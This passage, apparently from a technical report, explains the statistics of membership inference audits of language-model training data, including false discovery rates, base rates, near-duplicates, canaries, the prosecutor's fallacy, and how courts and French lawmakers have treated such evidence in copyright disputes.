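| 10,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 199,999 | 1 | 10 |

At a base rate of 1%, a pool of 10,000 records has only 100 members, and about half of them would have to outscore all 3,865 known non-members. No test of ordinary pretraining text comes close. The correction for an unlucky calibration set also tightens the limit, raising the shortest possible list from 200 records to about 920 when there are 1,000 known non-members.

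Screening a smaller pool helps. If the publisher had good evidence that a developer collected one set of 1,000 articles, it could screen only those, and six records would be enough. It would have to choose the set before looking at any scores, as it would when dividing a pool by base rate.

### Screening the OLMo 2 documents

Banaei and colleagues screened their documents at a q of 5%, using the control run as the reference. They divided the document pairs into five groups. For each group, they mixed its non-members with enough of its members to reach a chosen base rate, and calibrated on the non-members of the other four groups. The table shows how many members the procedure flagged:

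| Test | Base rate of 50% (4,832 members) | 20% (about 1,200 members) | 5% (about 250 members) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardized ratio | 54 | about 2 | essentially 0 |
| Standardized ratio, each type of document screened separately | 1,265 | 170 | 5 |

The plain ratio flagged no members at any base rate from 0.2% to 50%. Even when half the records in the pool are members, a PPV of 95% requires an LR+ of 19, and the plain ratio's LR+ was only 3.8 at an FPR of 1%.

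The standardized ratio flagged an average of 54 members across 50 ways of dividing the pairs, with a range of 21 to 94. Its lists also contained an average of three non-members, about 5% of the flags. The theoretical limit on the FDR for a half-member pool is 2.5%. The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because the FDR counts each empty list as free of errors, while the 5% is calculated from totals that don't.

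Screening each type of document separately worked much better, mainly for short texts. With the plain ratio, it flagged 617 members in half-member pools, 593 of them Stack Exchange posts. Long documents were still hard to flag. The standardized ratio flagged only 48 of 1,982 arXiv papers in half-member pools, and none at a base rate of 5% or less. A publisher with long articles, a low base rate and no control run should therefore expect an empty list. That would not show that the developer left its articles out.

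### When the known non-members come from shadow models

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add this kind of screening to existing attacks on image classifiers. The basic version of their method starts with extra records from the same source as the target's training data:

1. Train several shadow models on some of the extra records.
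2. Train a classifier to tell the shadow models' members from non-members by the models' outputs.
3. Use the classifier to score other extra records that no shadow model trained on. These scores form the calibration set.
4. Score the candidates using the target's outputs, calculate their p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Screening 7,000 records added only 0.01 seconds to an attack that took 138 seconds. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the FDR is at most the target multiplied by the share of non-members in the pool, if the candidates and the calibration records are exchangeable.

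That condition applies to the records, but the p-values compare scores. In the basic version, the calibration scores come from shadow models and the candidates' scores from the target, so the two sets of scores can have different distributions even when the photographs are exchangeable. The proof therefore doesn't solve the problem of carrying thresholds from one model to another.

One of their results suggests that the problem is real. They used LiRA with 64 shadow models on a pool where half the records were non-members, set a target FDR of 15% and measured 14.5%. They present this as close agreement with the theory, but under the theory the FDR for that pool should be no higher than 7.5%. A plausible explanation is that non-members got very small p-values about twice as often as they should have.

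The FDR was mostly below the target in the other tests, but the reported results cover only pools in which 25% or 50% of the records were non-members. With 25% non-members, an auditor could flag every record and still have an FDR of 25%. These results are therefore little evidence of what the FDR would be in a pool where 1% of the records are members.

Niu and colleagues calculate how much the limit on the FDR rises when the scores are not exchangeable. If the actual joint distribution of all the scores and an exchangeable one give every event probabilities within δ of each other, the limit rises by δ. A small shift that affects many records can make δ close to 1, and the limit is then too high to be useful.

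Near-duplicates could have this effect. If 5% of the non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data and outscore the whole calibration set, the PPV at a base rate of 1% can't exceed 17%, even with a target FDR of 5%.

### A confirming test helps only if its errors are different

Doctors often follow a positive screening test with another test, and an auditor can do the same. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds of membership by its test's LR+. Multiplying by both LR+ values is valid only if the tests' errors are independent given membership, meaning that among members, and separately among non-members, a flag from the screening test doesn't change the chance of a flag from the confirming test.

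Suppose each test on its own has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, an LR+ of 10. In a pool of 100,000 records with a base rate of 1%, the screening test gives 500 true flags and 4,950 false ones, a PPV of 9%. What the confirming test adds depends on how it treats those 5,450 records:

| Errors of the two tests | Members it flags again | Non-members it flags again | PPV after both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
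| Independent | 50%, or 250 | 5%, or about 248 | 50% |
| Partly shared | 80%, or 400 | 60%, or 2,970 | 12% |
| Identical | 100%, or 500 | 100%, or 4,950 | 9% |

In the middle row, the confirming flag multiplies the odds by 80/60, or 1.3. An auditor who multiplied by 10 would report a PPV of 50% when the true figure was 12%.

Tests based on loss are likely to share their false positives. The loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++ tests all use the same token probabilities, so anything that makes a non-member unusually predictable tends to raise all four scores. In the experiment with syndicated news stories, Min-K% flagged 97% of the absent originals and Min-K%++ flagged 82%, both at a nominal FPR of 5%, so at least 79% of those non-members must have received both flags. If the two tests were independent and kept to their nominal rates, both would flag only 0.25% of non-members.

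Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They describe a hypothetical court case in which an auditor presents flags as evidence, and the accused company discredits them by showing that the same attack also flags similar records it never used. The auditor could not answer this objection by running a second attack with the same weakness.

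Combining related scores into one test and measuring the error rate of that test is safer. Niu and colleagues fit a logistic regression to several scores, using known members and non-members. They then fix the weights and compare a document's combined score with those of separate known non-members, so the measured error rate includes any mistakes the original scores share. Without learned weights, adding a score can make a test worse. In the OLMo 2 experiment, adding Min-K%++ to the plain ratio lowered the AUC from 0.767 to 0.665.

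Several passages from one article need the same care because they share a subject and a style. To find documents where only a few passages stand out, Niu and colleagues convert each passage's p-value to cot(πp), where π is 3.14 and not the base rate, and average the results. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and a p-value of 0.001 becomes 318. If one of eight passages has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest are ordinary, the average is about 40, while a plain average of the p-values would hardly change. They then compare the document's average with the averages for whole non-member documents, so they don't have to assume that the passages are independent.

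An auditor who prefers two separate steps has to measure the confirming test's FPR on non-members that the screening test flagged, because the confirming test will be used only on flagged records. With 3,865 known non-members and a screening FPR of 1%, only about 39 would be flagged. Even if the confirming test flagged none of those 39, its FPR on such records could be as high as 7%.

### Long passages that the model repeats

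Checking for verbatim reproduction is less likely to repeat the loss tests' usual mistakes. The auditor gives the model a short prompt, such as the opening of an article, and checks whether it continues with the article's exact words. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) accept this as sound evidence if the passage is long (for example, 50 tokens) and hard to guess.

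Their argument compares the number of prompts the auditor tried with the number of plausible continuations. If all the continuations are about equally likely for a model that never trained on the text, then:

FPR ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If each of 50 tokens had only two equally likely options, there would be about 10^15 possible passages, and an auditor who tried a million prompts would have roughly a one in a billion chance of a false match. Real continuations are not equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly. A model can complete "1 2 3 4" without having memorized anything, and it can repeat a passage that the auditor put in the prompt. Standard legal wording and famous quotations are also poor choices for test passages.

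Reproduction misses most members, but a match can still be convincing. If the method found only one member in 1,000 and had an FPR of one in a billion, its LR+ would be a million, and a match would be right 99.99% of the time at a base rate of 1%. If the model failed to reproduce an article, that would be almost no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. The method needs only text replies, so a publisher can use it on a closed model.

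A membership test can help the auditor decide what to check. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers already use such tests to filter generated text before checking it with more demanding methods. The auditor doesn't need to know the filter's exact FPR, because a false flag only wastes some effort.

As with near-duplicates, a match doesn't show which copy the model trained on. Summarizing a book is much weaker evidence than reproducing a passage from it. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia pages and reviews.

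### Testing a collection instead of a record

Scores that are almost useless for single articles can be strong evidence about an archive, because random variation averages out and the effect of training doesn't. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, propose a test of this kind. The rights holder supplies a suspect set of published texts and a comparison set of private texts of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's loss then does the following:

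1. Divide both sets into two parts, A and B.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for every text. Many of them overlap.
3. Use part A to learn which scores separate the suspect texts from the private ones, and give each score a weight.
4. Calculate the weighted score for every text in part B.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts in part B look more like training data, on average, than the private ones.

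Learning the weights on separate texts matters because otherwise the test could find a difference just by choosing among 52 scores. Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each side, it separated training text from held-out text in all 20 parts, at a p-value below 0.1. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared held-out text with other held-out text, they found no false positives.

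A p-value limit of 0.1 is lax for an accusation, since it allows one false positive in ten. Twenty comparisons without a false positive are also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. But many p-values for real training text were far below the limit, some below 10^−30, so a much stricter limit would still have detected many of the parts.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the approach to single documents by treating each one as a collection of paragraphs. When a document has fewer than 30 paragraphs, it replaces the t-test with a rank-based test, which doesn't assume a bell curve.

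### How many documents are enough

The number of documents depends on the size of the average effect relative to its variation. Let d be the average difference between a member and its matched non-member, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. To detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false positive, a one-sided test needs about this many pairs:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 6.2 / d²

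Banaei and colleagues applied this kind of test to the OLMo 2 documents that appeared once:

| Score and reference | d | Pairs needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain ratio, control run | 0.71 | 13 |
| Plain ratio, retrained model | 0.68 | 14 |
| Plain ratio, earlier checkpoint | 0.27 | 87 |
| Standardized ratio, control run | 1.04 | 7 |

They checked the result for the control run by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs at random, and the test detected training in 81% of the draws. The figure of 87 is most relevant to outsiders, because they could rarely get the closer references. Most publishers have far more than 87 articles.

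These numbers assume that the developer used one document from every pair. If it used only a tenth of the publisher's articles, the average effect would be about a tenth as large and the test would need about 100 times as many pairs. It would need roughly 1,200 pairs instead of 13 with the control run, and nearly 9,000 with the earlier checkpoint.

The larger difficulty is finding suitable non-members. In the OLMo 2 experiment, comparison with unsuitable non-members made 13 unseen arXiv papers look like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding documents makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the publisher's articles score a tenth of a standard deviation too high for a reason unrelated to membership. A test with a nominal 5% false positive rate would then wrongly flag them as training data about 10% of the time with 13 pairs, 26% with 100 and 94% with 1,000.

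Niu and colleagues use a test that responds to any difference between the two sets of scores, including a difference in spread. They measure how far apart the two distributions are, then shuffle the labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large. The test can detect a collection in which only a few documents stand out. But it also gives a positive result if the publisher's articles score lower than the comparison set, which would not be evidence of training, so an auditor should check the direction of the difference.

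Fisher's method, the usual formula for combining the articles' p-values, assumes that the p-values are independent, which they are not when they all share one calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that, with three candidates for every known non-member, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% then has an actual rate of 20.5%. The rate approaches 50% as the number of candidates per known non-member grows.

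### Random text planted before publication

Zhang and colleagues raise two objections to using unpublished drafts as non-members. A final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and completeness, and publication changes what other people write. To illustrate the second objection, Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the real text of the book than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has a great deal about Harry Potter.

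Their solution is to plant random text that nobody will discuss. A publisher could put a random nine-digit number in the hidden code of each article's web page before publishing the page. Later, it would calculate the model's loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers in the same place. If the choice of number did not affect the model's training data, the real number's loss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it will be among the ten lowest exactly 1% of the time if there are no ties.

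In general, if the publisher chooses one text at random from N alternatives and flags it when it ranks among the top k, the FPR is at most k/N. The publisher knows this limit because it made the random choice itself. It doesn't need shadow models, older non-members or any knowledge of how the developer trained the target, and it doesn't have to assume that another model's error rate applies to the target.

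The method works for collections too, because the publisher chooses each article's number independently. For articles the model never trained on, the average rank should be near the 50th percentile. With 1,000 articles, an average below about the 48.5th percentile would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the test could detect a slight preference for the real numbers.

Despite its low FPR, the test may miss a page that the model trained on. A developer may strip hidden code from web pages before training, and a number that appears only once may leave too faint a trace to detect. Another site could also copy the page with its hidden number, so a positive result would show only that the model trained on some copy. The method can't help with articles already published, and the publisher needs the model's token probabilities to compare the losses.

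Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks, which a publisher can add by having a language model write or rewrite text with a secret preference for certain words. They cite research in which watermarks left a detectable trace in the trained model when only 5% of the training text had one. That is far more than one publisher's share of a frontier model's training data.

### A claim about a collection still has a prior

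The same formula applies to a whole collection, but the base rate is now the probability, before the test, that the developer used the collection. A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the developer used it. The table compares two tests based on the OLMo 2 results with the control run. The first uses 13 pairs and allows a false positive rate of 5%. The second uses 40 pairs and still has a power of about 92%, even though it allows a false positive rate of only 0.1%.

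| Probability before the test | After a positive result with 13 pairs (LR+ of 16) | After a positive result with 40 pairs (LR+ of about 920) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 14% | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |

A publisher that finds most of its archive in Common Crawl might reasonably start with a prior probability of 50% or higher. A court or regulator also has to consider how many other rights holders ran the same test. If 1,000 publishers test at the 5% level a model trained on none of their archives, about 50 will get a positive result, and those 50 are the most likely to complain.

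An auditor testing a collection can usually raise the LR+ by adding documents, which isn't possible for a single article. But the comparison set limits how high the LR+ can go. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the non-members are unsuitable in a way that makes an unused archive look used. The actual false positive rate is then at least 2%, however many documents the auditor adds, so the LR+ can't exceed 50. If the probability that the archive was used was 10% before the test, a positive result could raise it to no more than 85%.

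## How to report a flag and how to judge one

Anyone who receives a list of flagged articles should be able to recalculate the PPV and try other assumptions. The auditor therefore has to report every number in the calculation and where it came from. The table shows the minimum, filled in for an illustrative audit of 200,000 articles:

| What to report | In this audit |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 200,000 articles from before the training data ended, chosen before the auditor scored any of them |
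| Base rate and its source | 1% to 20%, from a search of a public web crawl and estimates of how much the developer filtered out |
| TPR | 8.8% (95% interval 7.2–10.7%), from 1,000 known members |
| FPR on non-members with no near-duplicate in the training data | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%), from 10,000 articles published after the training data ended |
| Near-duplicate check | About 2% of non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data (plausibly 1–4%), and the test flags 90% of these |
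| Unit claimed | The exact article |

The report should also explain how the auditor chose the known members and non-members, when they set the threshold, and how many tests they tried. An auditor who tries ten tests and reports only the one with the most flags has probably picked a test with an unusually high false positive rate on that pool.

A privacy audit should also state the cost of the test. Jebreel and colleagues note that EU data protection law considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved. They rate any test that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. A record that only LiRA with 256 shadow models can detect is therefore at less practical risk than one that a simple loss test can detect.

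### The audit from start to finish

The auditor first works out the achieved FPR, using the formula for a pool in which some non-members have near-duplicates in the training data:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.78%

Almost two-thirds of the false flags come from the 2% of non-members with near-duplicates. The LR+ is 8.8/2.78, or about 3.2. Without the near-duplicate check, the auditor would have calculated 8.8. The TPR is a high estimate for an outsider because it equals the best single-threshold result in the OLMo 2 experiment.

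| | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members in the pool | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Members flagged | 176 | 1,760 | 3,520 |
| Non-members with a near-duplicate flagged | 3,564 | 3,240 | 2,880 |
| Other non-members flagged | 1,940 | 1,764 | 1,568 |
| All flags | 5,680 | 6,764 | 7,968 |
| PPV for the exact article | 3% | 26% | 44% |
| PPV for the article or a near-duplicate | 66% | 74% | 80% |

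The PPV for the exact article is between 3% and 44%. Most flags are wrong throughout the auditor's range of base rates, because the whole range is below the break-even rate of 24%. Without the near-duplicate check, the auditor would have reported a PPV of 8% to 69% and might have told the publisher that most flags could be right.

The 2% share of non-members with near-duplicates is an estimate. If the share could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the PPV could range from 2% to 54%.

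Suppose the test flags 6,800 articles. That would imply a base rate of about 10% if 2% of non-members had near-duplicates, but 22% if only 1% did, so the count doesn't help narrow the base rate.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The auditor could defend this statement: "The test flagged 6,800 of the 200,000 articles. If 1% to 20% of all the articles were in the training data, we estimate that 3% to 44% of the flagged articles were."

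The audit would not support this claim: "The test has a false positive rate of 1%, so we are 99% sure that the developer trained on each of these 6,800 articles."

The second sentence is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that a non-member is flagged with the probability that a flagged article is a non-member. In this audit, the first probability is 2.8% and the second is between 56% and 97%. Replacing the 1% with the achieved FPR would change "99% sure" to "97% sure" but repeat the mistake.

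The name comes from criminal trials. A prosecutor might tell a jury that only one innocent person in a million would match the DNA from a crime scene, and that the defendant is therefore almost certainly guilty. But in a country of 60 million, about 60 innocent people would match.

The fallacy is more tempting when a score is very high. The pool has at least 160,000 non-members, so about 160 of them would score higher than 99.9% of the known non-members even if none had a near-duplicate in the training data. The publisher would commit the fallacy if it picked out one article with such a score and told a court that the odds of this happening by chance were one in a thousand.

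A flag roughly triples the odds that an article was in the training data, so a developer would be making the opposite mistake by arguing that the flags are worthless because up to 97% of them are false. Suppose the publisher has separate evidence, such as a leaked list of sources, that gives one article a 60% chance of having been included. A flag would raise that chance to 83%.

The auditor can be more confident in the weaker claim that the developer trained on a flagged article or a near-duplicate of it. This claim would be right for 66% to 80% of the flags, or 50% to 86% if the share of non-members with near-duplicates is uncertain.

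### How reliable a flag has to be

A flag that only prompts further inquiry can be useful even if its PPV is very low. Checking flagged articles is worthwhile if the PPV exceeds the cost of one check divided by the value of finding one member. If a check costs $10 and a confirmed article is worth $200 to the publisher, the PPV must be above 5%. In this audit, the publisher would have to check about 32 flagged articles to find one member at a base rate of 1%, but only two or three at 20%.

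A request for disclosure has no fixed minimum probability. Under the TRAIN Act, the copyright owner would have to swear to a good-faith belief. An owner who knew that the PPV might be 3% could hardly swear to such a belief about one article based on a flag alone. But the owner may have better grounds for believing that the developer used some of its articles, such as a test of the whole archive.

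In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. For a public accusation, an auditor might adopt the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require before a membership test counts as reliable. Even at that level, one in 20 articles would be named wrongly.

| Use | PPV needed | LR+ needed at a base rate of 1% | LR+ needed at 20% |
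|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead for further inquiry, with the costs above | 5% | 5.2 | Any |
| Civil finding on the flag alone | More than 50% | More than 99 | More than 4 |
| Public accusation | 95% | 1,881 | 76 |

The test in this audit has an LR+ of 3.2, so its flags can serve only as leads, and only if the base rate is above about 1.6%.

A PPV of just over 50% might not satisfy a court anyway. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus forced a driver off the road, and the defendant ran the only bus line licensed for that street. The court held that favorable odds were not enough without evidence about the particular bus. A flag is at least partly evidence about the particular article. But when the base rate is high, most of the PPV may come from what the developer did with other articles, and the developer could object on the same grounds.

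### What courts have relied on

Two US decisions in 2025 relied on evidence from the companies themselves. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rested on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Ross had trained its legal research system on material derived from its competitor's summaries of court opinions. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the court relied on a concession by Ross's expert and on its own comparison of the summaries with the training documents.

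A claimant without such documents is in a harder position. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders* (Morgante, 2025) describes how hard it is to prove use when the datasets are secret. This problem came up in August 2025, when a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement.

In November 2025, the court hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about deleted training datasets, Law360 reported. In January 2026, it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. In their motion for summary judgment, the authors accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating their books and copying them for training (Authors Guild, 2026).

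The news publishers in the same litigation claim rights in more than 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI's brief, summarized in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers' own experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of these. OpenAI argues there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million. If the experts are right, the base rate for the claimed works is 58%. At that base rate, a flag from even the weak test in the audit above would be right about four times in five, provided the test's error rates were the same.

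OpenAI's own statistics measure what its models produce. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million logs. In the authors' case, the company says at most 0.00007% of logs reproduced their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). These figures may matter for deciding how much harm the rights holders suffered, but they are very weak evidence about training, because few users ask for a particular article and models can't reproduce most of the texts they trained on.

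When Hendrix (2026) reviewed the case in November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the judge had not yet decided whether training on the works was fair use.

Courts have also begun to see evidence from models' behavior. In November 2025, a Munich court compared song lyrics with the outputs of OpenAI's models and found that the models had memorized the lyrics. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. Long verbatim passages are better evidence than a membership score for the same reason.

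A US judge must also decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to admit. One factor under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, is the method's known or potential error rate, so an auditor who can state only a nominal FPR would be vulnerable. *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the defendants in a copyright case over Mosaic's language models asked the judge to exclude a witness who had tested for memorization by prompting ChatGPT. The plaintiffs replied in August 2026 that the method easily met the standard (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

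Less evidence may be enough for a case to survive a motion to dismiss. Strike 3, an adult-film company, accuses Meta of downloading its videos to train AI models. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that Strike 3's exhibits could "arguably go beyond mere coincidence" and indicated that it might be too early to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seems Leery of Meta's Bid to Toss Porn Copyright Suit* (2026). Those exhibits concerned downloads, and none of the decisions described here relied on a membership-inference test.

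### When one clue is enough

The French bill would give flags a more direct legal role. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would have civil courts presume that a developer had used a work once a clue made this plausible. The developer could then try to prove otherwise.

France's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, reviewed a bill that would create a presumption that an AI developer used a work. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026) accepts a system's outputs, technical expert reports, scientific articles and public disclosures as clues, and notes that a single clue could be enough to trigger the presumption. A membership audit could presumably count as a technical expert report. The presumption would cover only the use of the work,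 so the developer could still argue that the use was legal.

In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, written for the National Assembly, Maurel (2026) gives examples of evidence that could trigger the presumption, including proof that a developer used pirate libraries and a model's memorization of protected text. Maurel also suggests that output in a creator's recognizable style could trigger it. Style seems to be much weaker evidence, because a model can learn a style from imitations and descriptions.

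One member of the Assembly, Thevenot (2026), objected in *Amendement N° AC15* that the standard was too low and proposed requiring several serious clues that agree with each other. The committee left the bill unchanged. As with a confirming test, requiring several clues would protect developers from false flags only if the clues could be wrong for different reasons.

If a court treated every flag in the illustrative audit as a sufficient clue, then at a base rate of 1% the developer would have to disprove the use of about 5,500 articles it never trained on. Developers told Maurel that finding one work among billions of pieces of data is technically impossible. Maurel replies that they are responsible for keeping track of their data, and that the law would encourage them to document it better. A developer with a searchable archive could quickly clear most of the 5,500 articles, but a developer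 without one could lose in court over articles it had never used.

The bill is not yet law. The Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November 2026, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). In March, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 to support a presumption that might not require any clue.

### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer

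Ertan and colleagues ask whether a membership test could serve as evidence if the developer had tried to hide what it trained on. They imagine a dispute with three parties. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and claims that the developer trained on the text. The accused developer may have reworded its training data beforehand. The judge never sees that data and must decide by checking whether the text's score exceeds a fixed threshold.

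They argue that for the evidence to be reliable in this setting, rewording a text without changing its meaning should barely change its score. Otherwise, the verdict could depend on the wording the developer happened to use.

Ertan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a language model with three billion parameters on five kinds of text, for three passes each. These conditions favored the prosecutor. The strongest test, the reference ratio, found 12% to 20% of members at an FPR of 1% when the training text kept its original wording and the fine-tuning method was light. Rewording the text weakened the signal but didn't always remove it. They conclude that membership tests are "insufficient, on their own" for copyright audits.

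The experiment mainly shows that a developer could make its use of a work harder to detect, not that more flags would be false. If a developer trained only on a reworded article, the original is a non-member, and a test for the exact article should not flag it. But the developer may have copied the original to reword it, and a copyright audit would miss that copying. Rewording also lowers the PPV, because the test finds fewer of the works the developer used while still falsely flagging works it didn't use.

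The assumption that the judge can't see the training data is realistic for some cases, but the New York orders show that courts can compel a developer to disclose a lot. A membership test is probably most useful before a court orders disclosure, when a rights holder is deciding whether to sue and what to ask for.

### What an unflagged record shows

A developer might point to the 193,200 articles that the test didn't flag and argue that the audit has cleared them. With a test this weak, it has barely changed the odds. The probability that an unflagged record is a non-member is called the negative predictive value:

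NPV = (1−π)·(1−FPR) / ((1−π)·(1−FPR) + π·(1−TPR))

For a test with a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%, at a base rate of 50%, the probability that an unflagged item is a non-member is 0.495/(0.495 + 0.481), or 50.7%. Before the test, it was 50%. The probability barely changes because the test leaves 96.2% of members and 99% of non-members unflagged.

In the illustrative audit, where the base rate is 20%, the test misses 36,480 of the 40,000 members. An unflagged article still has a 19% chance of being a member.

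The NPV can look impressive when members are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 99% of all the articles are non-members before anyone runs the test. Among the unflagged articles the share is 99.1%, and a developer could quote that figure truthfully.

A test has to find nearly all members before the lack of a flag is good evidence that a record wasn't in the training data. For a missing flag to lower the probability of membership from 50% to 5%, the test would need a TPR of about 95% at an FPR of 1%, and no test comes close to that on ordinary pretraining text. An unflagged benchmark question may still have been in the training data, and a patient whose record isn't flagged can't be sure that it was left out. A developer that wants to show it never used an article needs to produce documentation of its training data.
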